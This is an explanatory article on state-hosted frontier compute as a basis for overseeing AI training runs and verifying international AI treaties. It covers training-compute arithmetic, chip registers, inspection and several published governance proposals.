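# State-hosted frontier compute as a basis for overseeing AI training and verifying treaties

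## Training runs, data centers and what state hosting means

State-hosted frontier compute is a proposed way to oversee the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A government would own, guard or supervise the data centers where companies train their most capable models, called frontier models. Supporters hope this would let a regulator or international treaty inspectors know when a large training run begins, follow it, check it and, if necessary, stop it. The proposal depends on how companies make AI models and on one physical input, compute, which is the processing that computer chips do. Here the chips are mainly the specialized ones that train and run AI.

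### What happens in a training run

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The weights start out random. Chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the word that follows, calculate how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make those changes. They repeat this with further batches for weeks or months. The whole computation is called a training run, a term that also covers later rounds that change the weights substantially, for instance by rewarding the model for solving programming problems. The final weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Running the finished model to produce answers is a separate activity called inference.

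Memory is one reason a frontier training run needs many chips. Nvidia's 2022 H100, which analysts still use as a yardstick for other chips, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a study of how to predict the performance of AI hardware, gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 140 gigabytes, so just running it takes two H100s. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at the same two bytes each and need eleven H100s. Training the model takes considerably more memory.

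The other reason is time. To finish a training run within months, developers split each batch of text among thousands of chips. In the usual method, the chips must pool their corrections to the weights before the next step can start, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s, eight to a server, with connections of 400 gigabits per second between chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Newer equipment is packed more tightly, with one standard Nvidia rack holding 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which also gives the rack's dimensions and is a guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

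A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word a little more loosely, for any compute that works as a single system even when its parts are far apart. It adds that AI clusters are usually in one place because communicating over distance reduces efficiency. The reasons for keeping chips close are therefore technical and financial, and engineers have been developing methods that let them be farther apart. Epoch AI guessed in late 2025 that training at single sites would remain the norm for another two years, but warned that this was far from clear.

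### Counting a run

One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, say an addition or a multiplication, is one FLOP (floating-point operation). The size of a training run is the total number of them. Chip speed comes in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, which looks confusingly similar but is a rate. Four quantities give the total:

Total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × running time

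Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work on the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion, in a small run of about five days on 128 chips. Meta reached 38–43% on 16,384 H100s, according to *MLSYSIM*. Utilization is lower at that scale because faster chips wait for slower ones, work is spread unevenly, training pauses to save progress, and some chips slow down when they overheat. For a large run, 40% is a reasonable assumption.

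Take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about ten thousand times the *Deep Ignorance* run and in the range of real frontier models. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI used roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the processing speed of that many H100s, whatever the actual chips. At 40% utilization, the formula gives a run of just under five months. More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest run so far, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to a post by Nvidia's chief executive included in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. They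 are newer and faster than H100s, so the worked example does not estimate Astra's compute.

The formula is more useful to a regulator when solved for the number of chips. With 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, the example run would take 900 days. No developer would choose this, because one that waited a year and started with better chips and methods would finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. To finish in nine months, the example run needs at least 33,000 H100s. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, which implies over 40 megawatts for 33,000. Any run above a given FLOP limit therefore needs a data center and power connection of at least a certain size. That minimum size falls as chips improve. A FLOP limit that identifies dangerous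 models this year may also be too high later, once better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute.

### Why regulators turned to compute

Compute appeals to regulators mostly because the other inputs to a model are harder to control. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy for free once it is published, and governments have a poor record of stopping its spread. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and free countries rightly limit how far the state may control where people work. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that can do only one job at a time, and whoever holds them can switch them off.

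Sastry and colleagues derive from this the properties of compute that most later writing on the subject repeats. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster needs an industrial building with a great deal of power and cooling. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. It is also excludable, because an owner can keep users off the hardware. A very narrow supply chain reinforces these properties. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Several governments already use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies to a model.

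Training is also the stage where these properties matter most. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Nobody can monitor every group of chips that small, and theft or open publication can spread copies to people no regulator can reach.

These properties hold only imperfectly. Satellite images show rows of cooling equipment beside large data centers, but an owner could put a site underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Smugglers also evade American export controls on chips, and Epoch AI's middle estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

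A more basic problem is that finding a data center does not reveal what runs inside it. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has the computing speed of about 1.02 million H100s. The example run would occupy a tenth of it. The rest could be answering customers' questions or training other models, and the campus would look the same from the road. Large sites that only do inference are plausible, since inference has long taken most of the industry's compute. Older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon put it at 80–90% of the workload. Determining what a site is running requires access to its machines or their records.

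### The forms that hosting can take

"State hosting" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who could actually walk into the building and switch something off.

| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who controls doors, power and network | Who trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned site | The state | The state | Companies, as tenants |
| Private data center on government land | The state owns the land, a company the building and chips | The company, within the terms of its lease | The company |
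| Private site under government monitors | A company | The company, with monitors present | The company |
| Single national project | The state, or contractors under its direction | The state | One organization that the state directs |
| Jointly run international facility | Several states | Those states together | Whoever the agreement admits |

The government-owned site has a precedent in the American national laboratories, which run supercomputers for outside researchers. A lease of public land may give the state much less control. Unless the contract provides for inspection, guards or a right to cut the power, the government is only a landlord. A monitored private site is a declared facility, meaning that its owner has reported it to a regulator or treaty body and opened it to monitoring. It is not strictly state-hosted, since the state neither owns it nor controls its security, but it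 belongs in the comparison as the alternative that state hosting has to improve on.

In a single national project, the state is both developer and host, so the regulator is less separate from the developer, or not separate at all. In a joint facility, by contrast, no single government controls the site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's short brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists "neutral data centers" among its technical options. The parties would build and physically secure these centers together, and use them for sensitive computations that neither side would trust the other to host. These could be whole training runs or much smaller jobs, such as running one country's tests on another country's model.

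### Concentration, custody and monitoring

People who argue for or against these arrangements often conflate three things. Physical concentration means the chips are in few places. State custody means a government controls the site, including its doors, guards and power supply. Independent monitoring means someone other than the developer can observe what the chips do.

Concentration, custody and monitoring can each exist without the other two, as the 100,000 chips in the worked example show. If one company puts all of them on a single private campus and lets nobody in, the chips are concentrated, but the state has neither custody of them nor a view of the run. OpenAI's Astra run was physically close to this case because the company used a private site, regardless of what it chose to tell the government. If a defense ministry owns the chips, spreads them over twenty bases with 5,000 at each,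 and admits no outsiders, the state has custody alone. If ten cloud companies own the chips at dozens of sites and regularly send a regulator records of how much each customer used, the regulator can monitor their use, but the chips are scattered and in private hands.

The cloud case is close to a real proposal. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies that rent out compute should secure their sites, keep records of use, verify what customers tell the authorities, and cut off those who break the rules. Their scheme does not involve state custody. However, many of the largest providers are not independent, because they are partners of the AI companies they serve or are AI companies themselves. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme would also have to cover in-house provision.

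Whether inspectors are independent also depends on whom they are inspecting. A government's inspectors are independent of a private developer, as domestic regulation requires. But when they check their own government's compliance with a treaty at its national facility, they work for the party under suspicion, and giving the state more custody doesn't change that.

### What hosting is supposed to do

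Advocates of hosting say it serves four functions. Declaring a run means telling a regulator or treaty body, before it starts, who will train what, where, on how many chips and for how long. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the developer gives notice and the compute provider checks it before granting access to the machines. Monitoring means observing the run in progress, through power use, network traffic or usage records, to see whether it matches the declaration. Auditing means examining particular claims in depth, such as those about the training data or the safety tests. Pausing means stopping a run or a whole facility on command and being able to show that it has stopped.

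Auditing requires far more access than monitoring. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell training from inference, and measure how much compute a job has used, from information they mostly already have. Providers would currently need the customer's code and data to learn what data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular test.

In its strongest version, the argument for state hosting is that oversight has its best chance before a training run ends. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months, at a site whose power line and cooling plant a satellite can photograph. During the run, the model is in one place and one operator can stop it. Afterwards, it is a file that runs on a few dozen chips, and inspectors can't be sure of finding every copy. A regulator who relies on a company's reports has to trust much of what they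 say, whereas a state that holds the site can count the chips, meter the power, guard the weights against theft and halt a run without the company's help. If the law also forbids large clusters anywhere else, an undeclared one is a violation regardless of what it is computing, so inspectors can look for hardware instead of having to interpret software. Rival governments could build on the same arrangement by opening a short list of sites to each other's inspectors. They would not have to wait for chips with built-in verification of their use, a technology for which the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

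Much of this would also work at a private site. A law can require a company to admit government inspectors and meters and to declare its training runs. State custody adds the power to act if the company refuses, because the state already controls the site's access, security and electricity. Verifying a treaty also requires foreign inspectors who can see enough to be satisfied, and a government may be more reluctant to admit them to its own secure facility than to a commercial one.

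## Proposals to concentrate frontier training

Since 2024, researchers have published several detailed plans for concentrating frontier training. In some, governments would build or take over the sites. But under the most detailed treaty text, which has rules for chips, inspectors and training runs, companies could keep the data centers they own.

### A treaty without state ownership

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty and comment on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. By superintelligence they mean AI that outperforms people at every mental task, and they think that building it with anything like today's methods could easily kill everyone. They want to halt its development, for decades if necessary.

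The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The example run in the previous section, at 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 300 times that limit. A government would have to report each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, along with all the training code and data. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list in these runs, and would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

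An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its actions. Scher and colleagues expect each country to also run its own verification, including through satellites and other intelligence.

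All but the smallest clusters would have to be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. A country could not spread its chips over too many sites for inspectors to oversee, and the technical body could require it to use fewer. The access requirement might be, for example, that inspectors can reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

The commentary on chip consolidation states that none of this requires government ownership. A large private data center could keep its location and owner and continue running existing models for customers. People with smaller sets of chips might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. If inspectors couldn't verify that a site was following the rules, its operator would have to switch off the chips.

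Scher and colleagues want to consolidate chips mainly because inspectors can't yet check them remotely. They cite an estimate of two to five years for developing chips that could resist tampering by a capable state, and think physical access is the only workable option until then, short of destroying the chips. They also argue that consolidation should discourage countries from breaking out of the treaty. A country might do so by trying to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it, but rivals could more easily watch and strike a few known sites.

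Governments already place monitors at private sites without taking ownership of them. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

### An allied partnership in American data centers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions. Three would regulate training done by others. Countries would regulate their own developers, an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor how well they did it, and countries without the agency's certificate would get no advanced chips. The plan would concentrate frontier training runs in the fourth institution, a partnership of the US government, its allies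 and leading AI and chip companies.

Belfield bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States led and allies paid for different levels of access. Belfield admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending. The partners would pool their money, commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster and train a new model roughly every one or two years. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard the buildings, protect the networks and vet the staff. The United States would probably make the decisions, though allies could object or leave.

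Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers would not be banned, but any that stayed out would have to use older chips and train smaller models. The partnership could offer its finished model to users over the internet, or send the weights to licensed organizations in member countries. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations. The International AI Agency could oversee the partnership, the transfers and the license holders.

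China would not be a member, because the risk of theft would be too great, but Belfield thinks the arrangement could still reassure it. Partners have to tell each other when a run will start, how long it will last, how much compute it needs and what data it uses, and they could share some of this with China. A secret run would also be harder to arrange among several governments and companies than inside one ministry.

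That argument is reasonable for the partnership's own runs, but it is weaker evidence that the United States has no other project. Belfield answers that the larger the joint investment becomes, the less likely it is that a partner can afford a hidden project of similar size. This answer holds only while frontier training is too expensive to duplicate, and Belfield says better algorithms or advances in distributed training would weaken the case for all four institutions.

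Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five of them: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first on security. On feasibility, the private project comes first and the allied project last. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and he notes that the field has reached no consensus.

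### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a more recent research note that goes into far more detail about votes. Forethought studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI, and it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note models the project on Intelsat, the organization that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong and gives them so that others can criticize them.

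Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make China more willing to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and own the resulting models.

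The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty text in the note's appendix leaves out the founders' condition, which would allow the United States to seek the remaining votes from countries that joined later. Because the same text classes enforcement as a major decision, the United States could use its 52% of the votes to block enforcement against itself.

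Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards against the United States, the main host, taking over the data centers once AGI exists. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them.

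Belfield and Forethought disagree about where the chips should go. Belfield prefers sites close together in one country because spreading them out costs more, weakens security and makes monitoring harder. Forethought would spread them out so that no host can seize them all. Both have a point, since a site that is easy for inspectors to monitor may also be easy for its host to seize.

Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute of Grok 4. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the new model could not do much AI research by itself. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits and access to its models if they had "verifiably" stayed below the same limit. The plan allocates votes to the percentage point, but its draft treaty doesn't establish an inspectorate to check whether these countries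 had stayed below the limit.

### Projects run from Washington

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, describe four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. One is a US National Project, which they oppose. They base this scenario partly on *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for such a project, and partly on the writing of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. In this scenario, the US government takes more and more direct control of AI development, tries to stay ahead of China, and may hope to turn its lead into military dominance. It could nationalize the companies, start its own laboratory, back one developer or form a public-private partnership. Barnett and Scher don't specify which of these it would do, who would inspect the project, or whether the project would be a single effort or contain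 several.

Barnett and Scher rate the national project scenario as high-risk for losing control of AI, for war and for locking in a bad political order. They rate it as low-risk for misuse, since fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. They rate their preferred scenario, an internationally coordinated halt, as low-risk for everything except lock-in, which they rate as medium. Because they already favor a halt, the advantages they concede to a national project are more informative than their ratings. They think a national project could make it simpler to slow or stop American development later, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. The project could also turn to designing the technology for enforcing a halt.

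In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous if the US government puts all AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. The government might take control without buying any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require companies to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. It might use these powers to take up so much compute that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Whether the law permits this is disputed.

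Several of her seven safety features apply inside the project: reporting channels for worried staff, rules for pausing, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. A geopolitics division would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises. The most important feature for oversight is a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give it power to approve or forbid each large training run at a new level of compute, and certain uses of finished models within the project. Its members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors who work there.

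Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be stronger than one precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board can enter American nuclear weapons facilities, and the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. Hers could make binding decisions, more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She would add specialist auditors, possibly under their own inspector general, and a separate team whose only job is to estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage.

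All of these overseers would be American, so the Chinese government would have little trust in their assurances. To address this, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a separate team at a national laboratory, such as Sandia, develop ways to verify future treaties. The team would be outside the main project, so its staff would need less strict clearances and could work with foreigners.

The five proposals compare as follows:

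| Proposal | What it concentrates | Who owns the sites | Who inspects | Oversight meant to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Nearly all AI chips, in declared facilities | Existing owners, including companies | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | A ban on large runs, approval of medium ones, continuous monitoring |
| Allied partnership | Frontier chips and training, in the United States | A partnership of governments and companies | Possibly an International AI Agency | Risk assessments, model tests, control over transfers of weights |
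| Intelsat for AGI | AGI development, in one organization with sites in several countries | The international project | No inspectorate named | Votes on major decisions, kill switches, approval of large outside runs |
| US National Project | Frontier development, under US control | Open | Open | Open |
| Centralized project with safety features | AGI development, under direct US control | Open, since control need not mean ownership | A board with powers from Congress, and internal auditors | Approval of runs, risk estimates, pauses |

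### What the treaty text implies for state hosting

The MIRI draft relies on monitors at sites that companies may own, even though one would expect it to require state ownership if verification needed it. Scher and colleagues want much tighter limits than the other authors do, and they assume that the United States and China will suspect each other of cheating. They also considered stronger state powers, mentioning in their commentary that the US government could seize chips under the Constitution's Takings Clause if it paid for them, and that other treaties might treat AI data centers as military facilities. Advocates of state hosting therefore can't simply argue that a treaty would need it.

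The MIRI draft is less helpful on supervising permitted frontier training, because it bans such training. At most sites, its inspectors would only need to check that no large run was taking place. Inspectors under Belfield's or Forethought's plan would be overseeing the most advanced run in the world, and might need to know what was in it. The MIRI draft does provide for inspecting code and data at private sites, but only for runs at least a hundred times smaller than the example run. A company or government would guard the secrets of a frontier run much more closely.

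Theft also matters more if frontier training continues. Belfield doubts that companies would adopt the security needed to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a finished model unless the government required it and helped them. Staff might have to hand over their phones, work in windowless rooms and answer questions about their finances and relatives. The need for such security is a better argument for state custody than verification is, although a government could also impose these rules on a private site.

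State custody could also reduce foreign inspectors' access. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may have less access to sites that are sensitive for national security, with more reliance on automated checks. A government's own frontier facility would very likely qualify as such a site. Scher and colleagues think no large secret AI facilities exist yet, but they worry that governments will build them once they understand what is at stake, and that these facilities could undermine the treaty. A state that runs its own frontier clusters would have more of the staff and experience needed to build another in secret.

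### One Western project or several

Most of the plans for state or allied control would also reduce the number of developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans slightly against centralizing development. Forethought describes it as a rough research note, and the note's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

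A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, though its teams might still compete with each other. Forethought thinks the benefit of removing competitors could be small, because regulation could also restrain racing between several companies. Competition has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

Pooling all Western chips in one project might give the United States a longer lead over China, which would make it easier to slow down when the technology becomes dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The merged project could also be slow and bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. If American leaders had justified it as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder.

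Forethought is just as unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several projects and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate projects would. The government could also help several companies improve their security without merging them. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate too much power.

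Hastings-Woodhouse gives the best reply on safety, which is that competing companies have a reason to weaken their own safety rules. She cites an Anthropic policy that lets the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor gets ahead. A single project could set one standard for when to stop without falling behind a domestic rival. Forethought would answer that regulators could impose the same standard on every company. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well regulators can control several rich companies quickly, which neither side has tested.

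In 2024, Forethought asked what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough. Forethought attempted an answer in its 2026 Intelsat plan, which includes kill switches and divided weights, and it now tentatively favors an international project. But a host that controls the building has time to look for the kill switch and disconnect it. Divided weights may be the better safeguard, if the technology works, though the project would have to combine them whenever it wanted to use the model.

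A government site could host several competing developers rather than a single project. This would avoid much of the damage to competition that Forethought fears, but the race between the developers would continue. The state would also be able to shut off all of their compute, so part of the worry about concentrated power would remain.

### The case against government control

Adam Thierer wrote *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalization. Government ownership was gaining support in Washington at the time. Senator Bernie Sanders had argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials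 had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits.

Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Companies find out by competing, and failures are part of that process. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and political considerations would guide those choices. He also sees dangers for free speech and national competitiveness. He thinks broad taxes or generally applicable regulation would address concerns about AI with less damage.

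Supporters of public ownership dispute that this kind of competition is worth protecting. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes companies duplicating each other's enormous training runs to impress investors. It argues that publicly owned developers could cooperate and use only as much compute as the public benefit justified. The argument about waste is somewhat persuasive, but someone would have to estimate that benefit before the run, and Thierer argues that officials would do it badly.

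A more modest kind of public ownership answers him better. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) proposes that the government own and operate some AI infrastructure, such as cloud computing, and regulate private companies like utilities so that they have to compete. The paper argues that leaving national security to a few unregulated champions is itself a serious risk. A public data center of this kind would add to what private companies offer, and it might help competition if smaller developers could rent chips there that they couldn't otherwise get.

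The objection applies again if frontier models may be trained only at the public site. Chips are scarce, so the host would have to decide whose run goes first, which is the sort of decision Thierer doesn't want officials to make. Calls for public ownership have continued since his essay, including Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Thierer's argument applies most strongly to exclusive projects such as the allied partnership and has little force against the MIRI treaty's monitored private sites, though he might object to the treaty's ban on large runs. Belfield accepts that his plan could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and that everyone would then depend on a single approach to training.

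## Declaring chips and finding those left out

Before inspectors can oversee training, they need a list of where the chips are. The list has to be correct, meaning each site holds the chips its owner declared, and complete, meaning no owner has left any out. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting each site and counting the chips. Completeness is much harder to check because they have to look for buildings that nobody has told them about.

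### Building the register

Under the MIRI draft treaty, each government would order everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare them. Within 120 days it would send the treaty's technical body a register of these clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network connections between them. Scher and colleagues would have governments update the register at least every 90 days. Before anyone moved registered chips, even within a country, the government would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone could otherwise repair them and use them elsewhere.

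Governments would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company bought 2,000 chips but declared only 1,200, investigators can ask it about the other 800. Distributors' financial records and interviews with the technicians who build and maintain data centers can fill some of the gaps. To find smuggled chips, Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers.

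Foreign inspectors would see less of this evidence than the domestic authorities, and they would also have to consider whether the government itself was leaving chips out. Scher and colleagues propose letting inspectors check samples of the sales records and accompany officials when chips are moved. They think even a secret government program has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is a reasonable guess about chips already in use, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments expecting a future ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect.

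The next step is to bring the chips together. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move. To encourage owners to cooperate, governments could buy their chips or offer cheap electricity at the new site. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find the large data centers within days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because the receiving sites may first need more space and power.

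### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones because they come from few places. Besides TSMC's processors, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. The MIRI draft would start monitoring at the memory and processor factories and follow each chip through testing, packaging, assembly into a server and installation at a declared site. If the technical body couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. Some of the production lines also make smartphone chips, but inspectors could recognize AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

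*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting even earlier, with the machines and components that chip factories buy. It also proposes a global registry of chip production and sales, and a record of who holds each chip after its sale.

Members of the MIRI treaty could normally sell chips to each other, with the technical body keeping track, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any sale of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because AI chips usually last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the treaty. The two governments could also cap the number of chips made each year. If tracking proved impossible, Scher and colleagues see a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, though it would mean losing the benefits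 of those chips.

Barnett also thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, and would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to keep it that way. Governments could also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent chips in the cloud instead, so that nobody would have to search for those chips later.

### Where the limit of 16 chips comes from

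The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is tied to its limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, a format known as FP8, which is less precise than the usual 16-bit format but faster. The peak speed of an H100 in FP8 is about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50% utilization, 16 of them manage:

16 × (1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.50 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

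Dividing the two training limits by this speed gives the time needed to reach them:

10²² FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore reach the level that requires approval in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable. Their assumptions are realistic but optimistic about what the chips can do, which is sensible when setting a limit. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the same chips would need about 18 days to reach the approval level and about five years to reach the banned level.

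Cost and enforcement are also reasons to set the limit at sixteen H100s. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect hardly any hobbyists. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, although Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight.

The two-year figure is less reassuring for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, which sixteen chips could reach in 73 days.

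Larger clusters reach the limits much sooner, so Scher and colleagues would register them first. Their figures, with the times rounded, are:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
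| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

This schedule, from an appendix, conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The appendix is more believable about the smallest clusters. Most chips are in a few very large facilities, so the register would cover most of the world's compute early on, even while it lacked most of the clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that a staged process might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

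### How much hardware a violation takes

Other proposals set much higher limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would start with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Developers would have to report compute use above 10²⁵ FLOP, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposals and lists the same two levels for *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. It also lists Al Ramiah and colleagues as proposing a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP, but they give that number only as an example of an initial ceiling, above which a run would receive more scrutiny.

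A limit's height determines how small a cluster the authorities have to be able to find. Epoch AI's estimate that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense gives a rough way to compare the proposals. The last column below shows how many H100s could reach each ban in nine months, assuming FP8 and 50% utilization again:

| Proposal | Ban above | Reporting, licensing or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in nine months |
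|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | About 43 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | None given | About 430 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 43,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 43,000 |

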